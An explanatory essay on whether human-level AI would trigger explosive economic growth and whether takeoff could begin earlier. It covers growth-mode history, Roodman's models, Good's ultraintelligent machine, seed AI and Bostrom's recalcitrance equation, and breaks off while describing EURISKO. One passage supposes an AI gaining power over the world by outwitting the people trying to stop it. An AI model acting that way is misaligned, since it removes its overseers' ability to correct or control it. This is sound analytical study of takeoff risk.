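# Human-Level AI as a Trigger for Rapid Growth, and Whether Takeoff Can Begin Earlier

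## Growth rates, human-level AI and takeoff explained

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, at no greater cost. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether its arrival this century would move the world economy to a much faster rate of growth, as farming and then industry did. They also disagree about whether AI could speed up its own development enough to start such a change before it reaches human level. Writers on the subject call the change a takeoff, meaning a period in which AI progress, or AI-driven growth, becomes much faster.

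The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with the long history of economic growth, and in the fourth chapter he considers how quickly a human-level machine might surpass humanity. That autumn Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, led a weekly online reading group on the book. In her opening notes, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), she discusses how growth and machine intelligence might each affect the other, and cautions that "human level" might be the wrong point from which to start measuring takeoff.

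### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given period, usually a year. The doubling time gives the same information and is easier to compare across eras. It is approximately 70 divided by the annual percentage rate. Bostrom calculates that if the world economy keeps growing at the pace of the fifty years before he wrote, the world will be about 4.8 times richer by 2050 and about 34 times richer by 2100. Those figures imply growth of roughly 4 percent a year, or a doubling time of about 17.5 years. The approximation works at low rates, but at 30 percent a year it gives 2.3 years, while exact compounding gives 2.6.

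A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate, such as the farming era or the industrial era. Bostrom observes that each mode has been much faster than the one before it. Using estimates by the economist Robin Hanson, he calculates that one more step of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. At that rate, output would double 26 times a year, multiplying about 67 million times.

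Even that would be exponential growth, because the doubling time stays fixed. Exponential growth follows dY/dt = gY, where Y is output and g is a constant growth rate, so the economy grows by the same proportion each year. In explosive growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the simplest version, the rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so that dY/dt = aY², where a is a constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 40 years, at which point the equation gives infinite output. No real economy can be infinite, so the equation is best read as describing growth that keeps accelerating until something the equation leaves out stops it.

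Grace points out that over the last few thousand years, the world economy's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size. Extrapolating from the thousand years up to 1950 would have predicted an infinite economy in the late twentieth century.

The distinction applies to AI capability as well as to output. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, associates fast takeoff with explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself increases. Takeoff in the broader sense only requires progress to become much faster than before, so a single jump to a higher but steady rate would also count.

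### From AI to growth, and from growth to AI

The more familiar inference is from AI to growth. If machines could do people's intellectual work, output might grow faster than ever before, and past jumps in growth make another more plausible. Grace's summary also gives the inference from growth to AI. A prediction of much faster growth is some reason to expect machine intelligence, because it is hard to imagine people sustaining such an economy by themselves when they are so slow. Bostrom finds it hard to conceive of an economy doubling within weeks unless it has minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones.

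A person can hold either of these claims without the other. The inference from AI to growth assumes that human-level AI is sufficient, or nearly so, for a jump in growth, while the inference from growth to AI assumes that it is necessary. Someone who thinks regulation or an energy shortage would hold the economy back even after human-level AI arrived can still agree that no purely human economy could double every fortnight. Someone else might expect AI to raise growth a great deal but think other inventions could too.

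The larger the jump in growth, the stronger the evidence for human-level AI. If the economy doubled every two weeks, people could hardly make decisions fast enough to keep up. A rise from 4 to 8 percent a year would be very large by modern standards, but the economy would still take about nine years to double, which is enough time for people to train, build and reorganise a good deal. A moderate acceleration like this would therefore be much weaker evidence of human-level AI.

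A reader might also count the same evidence twice, by taking the history of growth as a reason to expect human-level AI and then taking human-level AI as a reason to expect a jump in growth, without noticing that both expectations rest on the same history. Bostrom avoids this. He says at the outset that he does not place much weight on the history, and later that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on extrapolating past growth.

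### What counts as human level

Definitions of human-level AI vary. In the surveys Bostrom relies on, it means a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They contrast this with a stricter standard in expert surveys, under which machines must outperform people at every task. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, reserves AGI for AI that could perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, though he allows that many narrow systems working together might qualify.

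Grace lists price first among the ambiguities in "human-level AI". A machine that matches a person at any cost is quite different from one that does so for a person's wage, especially in its immediate effects on society. The difference is decisive for growth, because nobody has much reason to use a system that costs ten times as much to run as the worker it replaces. She also considers machines that put almost everybody out of work because they are cheap, even though they often do the job worse. Replacing workers is a poor test of human-level ability on its own, since almost everyone used to work in farming and tractors and other farm machines would have passed that test long ago.

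Machine skills are uneven, so if human level means being at least as good as a person at each mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them. An Open Philanthropy review of AI forecasts, last updated in 2016, similarly argues that wherever one sets the threshold, a machine that has just reached human performance at the last remaining occupation will probably be vastly superhuman at many or most of the others. AI could therefore far exceed people at much of what they do for some time, perhaps a long time, before it meets the definition.

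This is why Grace warned that predictions about human-level AI might start to apply before any system was technically human-level. If growth, or AI's own improvement, depends on a particular set of abilities, AI could gain those abilities before it reaches human level in others.

### Three meanings of "before human level"

The claim that takeoff could begin before human level is ambiguous, because AI can fall short of people in at least three ways that matter:

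- Before general parity: there is still intellectual work of some kind, in any field, at which AI does not match people.
- Before research parity: AI does not yet match people at AI research in particular.
- Before full research automation: people still do some of the work of AI research, even if machines do most of it.

A machine that matched people at all intellectual work would match them at AI research too. AI can also reach human level at research before it does so at everything else, and many accounts of takeoff assume that it will. Full automation of research could come either after AI matches human researchers or before. The Open Philanthropy report distinguishes AI that could perform a task from AI that could automate it, which also requires the computing power to run enough copies to replace the people who do the task now. A laboratory with an AI that was excellent at research but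 too few chips would therefore still employ human researchers. Automation would come first if, as in Grace's case of the cheap but inferior worker, a company handed over all its research to systems that were somewhat worse than its staff but far less expensive.

The claim that takeoff can begin before human-level AI can mean two things. The first is that AI takes over all of AI research while it still cannot do the work of a good trial lawyer, and progress then becomes several times faster. Takeoff would begin before AI reaches general parity with people, but after people have left AI research. The second is that AI takes over only the coding and the running of experiments, and progress becomes several times faster even though people still decide which experiments are worth running. This is a much bolder claim, because progress has to accelerate while human work still sets part of the pace.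 Evidence for the first claim may not support the second.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper on limiting the growth of AI computing power, models takeoff as a period that starts with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. By definition, then, takeoff starts before AI reaches general parity with humans. It also starts before AI fully automates research, if research includes anything beyond engineering, such as choosing what to investigate. Because the model assumes this starting point, it is not evidence that takeoff would really start there.

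A participant in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Grace's session on Bostrom's fourth chapter, went further and suggested that takeoff might involve no general intelligence. On this view, an AI could be enough for takeoff if it optimised very well in one area critical to civilisation, such as warfare or financial trading, and could outwit the people who tried to stop it. This takeoff would increase the AI's power over the world without necessarily speeding up AI research.

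### Recursive self-improvement

Most accounts of an early takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more. A single program rewriting its own code is an extreme case of this. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) reports researcher Eric Drexler's view that self-improvement lies on a continuum. At one end, the entire world works to improve a system, and at the other, a single system improves only itself, with little outside help. Technology already contributes to its own development in the broader sense.

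Feedback of this kind can be real but tiny. *Superintelligence 6* considers what would happen if Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Google's employees also search the web, perhaps for a couple of minutes a day, or about 0.5 percent of their working time. The improvement would save them 0.05 percent of their working time, so the next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast, a difference nobody would notice. The existence of a feedback loop therefore doesn't show whether AI's contribution to AI research is this small or far larger.

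*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean that such feedback drives explosive growth in the most advanced AI capabilities, at least for some period. This does not require a single system to improve itself. The paper adds that anyone who assumes the feedback loop will explode, rather than peter out, needs to justify that assumption.

### Where takeoff begins

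Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it reaches strong superintelligence. Barnett quotes him as defining strong superintelligence as intelligence vastly greater than that of present humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. On the curve Bostrom draws, human level comes before what he calls crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work.

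A takeoff in Bostrom's sense therefore cannot begin before AI reaches human level. If AI tools doubled the speed of AI research for five years before the first human-level system appeared, that system would arrive earlier, but his measure of takeoff would not include those five years. His definition is useful for the problem he had in mind, how long people would have to react once a human-level machine existed, but it gives no reason to think an earlier acceleration unlikely.

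In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. This period ends about where Bostrom's takeoff begins. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year. Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent fairly arbitrary. An isolated success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5 percent, and at 50 percent the transformation might already be under way. He equates 20 percent with about $10 trillion a year, since world output is near $100 trillion and about half of it pays for labour. He chose this earlier period because he thinks the larger disagreement about takeoff concerns the path from very useful AI to human-level AI.

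Two people could therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast. If AI took ten years to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to being able to do all of them, and then one week to reach strong superintelligence, takeoff would be slow by Davidson's measure and fast by Bostrom's.

Other definitions don't refer to human-level AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes takeoff as the transition from some level of AI capability, more advanced than that of its time, to a much higher and riskier one. Barnett also collects several economic definitions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the belief that growth never becomes very high after AI is developed, with 30 percent in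 one year as a tentative threshold. Tobias Baumann proposed measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises, partly to avoid thresholds such as "human-level", which he expects AI to cross in some fields but not others. All of these definitions allow for an early takeoff, and whether one will occur is an empirical question.

### Capability and output

A takeoff in AI capability and a takeoff in economic output are different events. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) says that takeoff speed refers to how fast the intelligence of AI systems changes, not to the changes people perceive around them. The Open Philanthropy report considers an economic measure, the number of years it takes for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) to rise from 5 to 30 percent. Statisticians can measure this easily, but AI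 capabilities might grow explosively and have little effect on GDP, or a very delayed one, because of bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy.

Output could also accelerate for a while with no takeoff in capability, if firms spread existing systems through industries that had hardly used them. Or capability could take off inside a few companies years before the effects appeared in national accounts. The question of whether human-level AI would trigger rapid growth is mainly about output, while the question of whether takeoff can begin earlier is primarily about capability. Even if takeoff can begin earlier, we still wouldn't know when, or whether, the wider economy would follow. AI researchers seem to expect a long delay. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 69 years before the median date for the full automation of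 labour, which requires the economy to use such machines.

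## What the long-run history of growth shows

Bostrom's figure of one doubling every two weeks comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until December 2000). Many writers had described the past as a series of eras, each with its own pace of growth. As far as Hanson knew, nobody had fitted such a series to figures for the whole world economy and asked what it implied about a further era.

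### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BC to AD 2000. Most came from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), who combined estimates of population and income per head. DeLong had no income figures for the years before 1820, so he inferred income from the rate of population growth. Hanson replaced the oldest part of the series with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

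In Hanson's preferred model, each mode is an exponential curve. He joined the modes with the formula C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. At a = 1, C is the sum of the two outputs. Larger values of a make the change sharper, and values near zero make it very gradual. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, with an average error of 1.7 percent.

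| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

In Hanson's curve, industry arrives so gradually that it overtakes the older modes only in 2020, and growth would approach a doubling time of 6.3 years some time after that. The world economy has never doubled that fast, and when Hanson wrote, it was doubling roughly every 15 years.

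Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) by the earlier speed-up factor of 246 gives a little over 9 days, and dividing it by the other factor, 144, gives 16 days. He took a third factor from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared. The human economy grew roughly 150 times faster than that during the hunting era, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of about 15 days. Hanson acknowledged that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output.

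The close agreement among Hanson's three estimates, which range from 9 to 16 days, depends on how he joined the curves. He also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which has the same number of adjustable parameters and an average error of 1.8 percent. In that version, the industrial revolution becomes two smaller steps, with the doubling time falling from 860 years to 58 and then to 15. Repeating the past speed-ups then gives a next doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson preferred the other model because the 58-year mode seemed to be there only to smooth the transition. His preference is reasonable, but the two models fit the past almost equally well, and their forecasts range from nine days to four years.

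Hanson's own estimates changed within this range. In June 1998, he announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the next mode might have a doubling time of between one month and four years. The abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000), gives a doubling time "measured in days" and says the history only "weakly suggests" it.

### Dating the next mode

Predicting when the next mode will begin also requires an assumption about how long modes last. Hanson first assumed that world output doubles a similar number of times in each mode. He estimated 8.9 doublings for hunting, 7.6 for farming, and more than 9.2 for industry by 2000. A new mode would have begun in 1976 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming, or in 1996 if it had lasted for as many as hunting, but both years had passed without one. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brain size did, the next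 mode would begin in 2072.

Hanson then counted how many times each mode's own output had doubled while that mode dominated, which moved the dates to 2067, 2075 and, using brains, 2120. The sum of four exponentials gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, so the candidate dates span two centuries.

More careful curve-fitting could not have narrowed this uncertainty much, because there are so few past modes. If, as Hanson assumed, the number of doublings in each mode is an independent draw from the same distribution, the third of three modes has a one in three chance of having the most doublings. It is therefore unsurprising that industry has doubled more times than either earlier mode. But the economic record contains no mode with more doublings from which to judge how many more industry could have.

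Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. It estimated the industrial doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but it put the date at which industry would dominate at about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

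He also worked out what people would see as a new growth mode began. If the mode had a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and first became noticeable in 2041, it would raise that year's growth rate by about 6 percent, for instance from 4 percent to 4.24 percent. Within six years the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The choice of 2041 is illustrative, and any other starting year would give a similar picture. If he is right about the shape of the transition, people would get little warning from national accounts.

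### Population, ideas and continuous acceleration

Hanson describes growth as a series of distinct modes, but the same history can also look like a single process that has been speeding up all along. The best-known explanation of that process is the economist Michael Kremer's. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines two assumptions, that more people produce more new ideas and that technology limits how many people the world can support. Unlike a plough, an idea can be used by any number of people at once, so one discovery can raise output everywhere.

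In a simple version of the model, output is Y = AP^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. If people have more children whenever they can feed them, income per head, Y/P, stays at a subsistence level m. Population is then P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)), so it can grow only if technology does. If technology grows at a rate cP, because each person has a small chance of a useful idea, then population grows at the rate cP/(1−α). This rate is proportional to population, so growth is explosive.

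Kremer tested this against estimates of world population over the past million years and found that, for most of that time, the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. He also found that, among societies with no technological contact with one another, those that began with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison tests the mechanism without relying on the shape of one long, uncertain curve.

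David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, gave the idea its most careful statistical treatment. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out random shocks, his equation is

growth rate = sY^B + δ,

where s and δ are constants and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, as in Kremer's model. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46 percent. Any value above zero sends output to infinity at a finite date.

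Roodman had hoped that adding random shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but it made almost no difference. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model reaches infinity in 2047 in the median case, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He does not believe this literally. In a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he notes that the model omits factors such as the time innovations take to spread and the energy and natural resources an economy needs. When he added resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it seems from two centuries of fairly steady growth, and that output could surge or plunge.

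### How the loop broke, and how AI could restore it

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an explosive curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinite population in 2026, and they gave the date, apparently as a joke, as Friday 13 November. Their projection failed within a decade. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

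It went wrong because rising output stopped making the population grow ever faster. Until about 1800, most of the world lived barely above subsistence, and better farming mainly led to more farmers. As societies grew richer, people began having fewer children. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from nearly 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

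Output and income per head kept growing, but growth no longer sped up as the economy got bigger. In the United States, income per head has grown at about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, even though the economy became many times larger. Roodman finds this steadiness harder to explain than the earlier acceleration. Standard growth models produce a constant rate largely because they assume that technology and labour grow at constant rates. He therefore cannot rule out that the steady period is a pause of a century or two in the acceleration.

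AI could restore the loop because an economy can make more machines, unlike children, simply by spending more on them. If machines can do people's work, extra output can again pay for extra workers, some of whom can do research. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), traces the loop from more capital to more output and back to more capital.

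Roodman illustrates the arithmetic with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment adds one unit to every input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so it adds 4 units to each input, taking them from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. By the same rule, the next generation takes every input to 42 and output to 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. If investment could not increase the amount of labour, each round would add much less.

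*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that results like this depend on a precise condition. If returns to the inputs an economy can accumulate are even slightly less than proportional, growth from accumulation alone eventually slows. This is correct as long as technology stands still. In Roodman's main example, natural resources are fixed, so doubling all the other inputs except technology gives slightly less than double the output. Growth still feeds on itself, because investment also improves technology. He calculates that this would stop only if each doubling of the level of technology made further progress more than 500 times as expensive. American data from 1930 to 2015, which he reworked to fit his model, suggest about eight times. The margin is wide, but the calculation assumes that inputs can replace one another fairly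 easily. Tasks that only people can do could still hold output back, however many machines the economy built.

### Weak data and rival curves

All of these curves depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. In *WEEK 2*, a page of notes for a graduate course, DeLong (2026) introduces a table of the very long run as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Published estimates of past population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman explains that this is partly because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's work. The error margins he borrows from climate researchers are 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

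Income figures are weaker still. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman assumes that everyone lived on $400 a year. From then until 1500, he has income estimates for only a few dates, and between them he assumes that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows average income falling between 1300 and 1400, though historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe. Much of the early output series is therefore based on population estimates and an assumption about income.

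Hanson's hunting mode depends on very few data points, and Roodman found a problem with one of them. The source for the estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC multiplied an area by a population density, but the correct product is 9.65 million. That would exceed the estimated population of about 4 million at the start of farming. Hanson's average doubling time may still be roughly right, since the older figures he discarded imply one of about 200,000 years, which is close to his. But an average over a million years does not show that growth was steady, and Hanson's model requires steady growth during the mode.

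Roodman's dates shift only modestly when the data change. When he divided the most ancient output figures by about 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Starting the data in 1 million BC instead of 10,000 BC gave 2041 or 2060, depending on how he treated the years after 1950. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had earlier estimated 2052, give or take ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), but Hanson's best explosive curve reached infinity in 2004.

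Recent growth has been a bigger problem for these curves than errors in the ancient data. When Roodman stopped his data in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047. The smooth version of his curve implies growth of more than 6 percent a year in 2019, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year. Hanson's preferred curve implies a doubling roughly every 13 years over that period. His data include an allowance for better and more varied goods, which would reduce the actual doubling time from 19 years to perhaps 16, but growth would still have been slower than his curve implies.

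Output during the industrial revolution was higher than Roodman's model would predict. When the model is fitted only to earlier data, actual output in 1820 falls at about the 95th percentile of its simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern of growth, as in Hanson's account.

Ben Garfinkel, who had commented on Roodman's drafts, made the most sustained case against continuous acceleration in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He tested and rejected the claim that growth was roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He argued that the data are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating much before the industrial revolution, and that Kremer's main regressions establish little more than that population growth is faster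 now than it used to be. He also collected radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. He considered Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative, but thought it more likely that growth within each era had been messy, with a rough ceiling on its speed.

In his reply, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong threshold. Garfinkel's evidence counts against B = 1, but a value of 0.55 also leads to infinity, so the test should be whether B is above zero. Roodman also argued that you can't say which curve fits better without specifying how the errors should behave, because any curve fits if the errors can take any value. Kremer had checked that his errors looked random, and Hanson had not. The AI researcher Paul Christiano added that a model with three separate exponentials has more numbers to choose, so any particular version of it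 starts out less probable.

Roodman conceded that growth might well have accelerated in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. But he denied that episodes make an explosion less likely. If Hanson's next mode doubled output every two weeks, a further mode could follow within months or even days, and the series would also accelerate toward infinity.

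I think Roodman is right about the threshold, and his point about errors shows a gap in Hanson's method. Neither point resolves Garfinkel's complaint about the data. If nobody can tell whether growth was accelerating between AD 1 and 1700, then an estimate of B depends largely on the contrast between the distant past and the last three centuries, and a single jump in the growth rate would also produce that contrast.

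### What past jumps can show about AI

Both past jumps in Hanson's model happened without machine intelligence, so the record doesn't show whether machine intelligence raises growth. He explains the jumps by saying that some ways of growing become possible only once an economy is large, dense or advanced enough. That could be true of AI or of something else. He brought in computers only after making the extrapolation, as one possible cause of such fast growth, and mentioned nanotechnology as another. His separate model of an economy with machine intelligence is based on assumptions about technology rather than on these curves.

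History suggests that an early acceleration might appear first in a small part of the economy. Hanson noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If scientific activity was central to the industrial growth mode, then that mode was growing at close to its eventual pace within a small sector long before it affected total output. Christiano described how AI could repeat this pattern. An automated sector that doubled every year or two would add about 5 percentage points to world growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. But Hanson also warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Rapid growth in AI would therefore be consistent with either the start of a new growth mode or an ordinary boom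 that later levels off.

Economic growth has become far faster before, and it could do so again. This history is most useful against the argument that forecasts of a jump need extraordinary proof because growth has always been slow and steady. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that this argument fails whether past growth accelerated continuously or moved through a series of modes. Data on past output can't establish whether human-level AI would cause the next jump, or whether a jump could happen without it, because that depends on what machines can do and how an economy would use them.

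## Arguments about whether self-improvement needs a human-level machine

We can't infer from past growth how capable a machine must be before it can improve itself, so people have mostly argued about how self-improvement would work. The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument. Later writers have tried to weaken his premises or doubted that an intelligence explosion follows from them.

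### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

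Good's argument shows at most that an ultraintelligent machine is sufficient for an intelligence explosion, not that one is necessary. His machine is also far above human level, so his premises don't directly cover a machine that only matches people.

A machine that meets Good's definition might still not be enough to start rapid self-improvement. Good compares the machine with "any man", but thousands of people might have worked on its design. A machine that outdid each of them individually could still achieve less than all of them together, unless it was very fast or cheap enough to run in many copies. Rapid self-improvement also requires that better designs exist and that they can be found, built and tested without long delays.

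The argument depends only on the machine's ability to design AI. A machine that far surpassed people at this but was hopeless at law and medicine would satisfy the premise equally well, unless designing AI turned out to depend on those other abilities or on the general intelligence behind them.

### Seed AI and the nuclear pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, built his account around a machine of this narrower kind. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a "seed" AI, designed for self-improvement, that goes on to become superintelligent. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a system that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. Such a system would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach human level only after many rewrites, so the takeoff would begin below human level.

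In a table in his 2001 work, Yudkowsky assumed, as a safety margin, that self-modifying systems "without general intelligence" can start an open-ended build-up of complexity. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic and a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much. He thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, but the table is a guide to what designers should prepare for, not evidence that a system without general intelligence could take off.

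Yudkowsky made his positive case later, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that people have improved their tools and methods for thousands of years with much the same brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that makes the discoveries. He compared what might follow to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up layers of graphite and uranium.

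Whether a reactor sustains itself depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, each chain of fissions dies out. One initial fission leads to k more, then k², then k³, for a total of 1/(1 − k), which is 10 fissions when k is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At k = 1 the chain can continue indefinitely, and above 1 it grows until something stops it. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

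For AI, k would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The faster search engine in Grace's example has a k of about 0.005, because a 10 percent improvement saves Google's staff only 0.05 percent of their time. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence once it passed a similar critical point. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier proposed a "critical size" above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves.

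The comparison shows how a small change in a system can have a very large effect, but it doesn't show where the critical point lies for AI or link k = 1 to human ability. AI also differs from uranium in that one uranium atom is as easy to split as the next, while an AI that has made the easy improvements has only harder ones left. Its k could therefore rise above 1 and then fall below it again.

Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) argued that a process able to improve other processes should either stall or explode when turned on itself, and that steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. This holds for a system that supplies all its own inputs. But if people keep adding researchers and chips, progress can be steady for years even when k, the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, is well below 1. Steady progress in AI therefore doesn't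 show that the feedback is absent, nor does it show that k is close to 1.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom expressed the same idea as a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one unit of improvement. The rate of improvement is therefore optimization power divided by recalcitrance. As Grace notes in *Superintelligence 6*, this equation is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about how the two quantities change.

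Suppose a system does most of the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I² and growth is explosive. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel, and intelligence increases by the same amount each year.

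Bostrom's worked example uses falling recalcitrance. He supposes that people put in roughly constant effort and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticises this example at length, gives its results in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022): intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

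These figures can be reproduced by letting x be the machine's effort as a multiple of the human team's:

dx/dt = cx(1 + x), where c = (ln 2)/18 per month

In the brackets, 1 is the team's effort and x is the machine's. Starting from x = 1, the equation gives all three of Bostrom's times without using human level. This starting point is crossover, where the machine contributes as much as the people working on it.

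Bostrom defines crossover as the point after which a machine's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's. He drew it after human level, but his definition doesn't require that order. How much the machine contributes depends on how good it is at AI research, how fast it runs and how many copies there are. A single human-level machine in a laboratory with a thousand researchers would contribute about a thousandth as much as they do. A large number of machines, each somewhat worse than a human researcher, might contribute more than the researchers if the machines' work could be combined.

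The equation also shows some acceleration before crossover. When the machine contributes a tenth as much as the team, its capacity grows 10 percent faster than it would with the team alone, and at crossover it grows twice as fast. Going from x = 0.1 to x = 1 takes about 44 months instead of 60. If recalcitrance fell as Bostrom supposes, people would therefore have several years of moderately faster progress before the final 18 months.

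Grace doubted several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He suggested that a new human-level system could improve quickly by reading the internet or by running on more hardware. She replied that its developers would probably have used both before it reached human level. Language models support her point, since companies trained them on enormous amounts of online text while they were still far below human level at most work.

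Grace also looked for evidence that more effort speeds up research, using renewable energy as her example. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of technical progress. This quick look at one field suggests that a surge of interest in AI would not automatically produce an equal surge in useful optimization power, though it doesn't show that money has no effect. Grace thought optimization power might well increase, but that Bostrom had given too little reason to expect one project to rival the rest of the world in improving itself.

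### EURISKO and the case for a threshold

Programs that modify themselves have existed for decades, and the early ones stalled. The best-known is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. His earlier program, AM, started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for forming new concepts and judging which were interesting. It arrived at whole numbers, multiplication and primes, but then made fewer discoveries because its heuristics were suited to sets and it couldn't make new ones suited to numbers.

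EURISKO was Lenat's attempt to remove that limit. It worked in a loop:

1. EURISKO stored each heuristic in the same form as its other concepts, with separate entries for when to use the rule, what to do and how useful the rule had been.
2. It applied the heuristics to a subject, such as a war game, and adjusted their scores according to the results.
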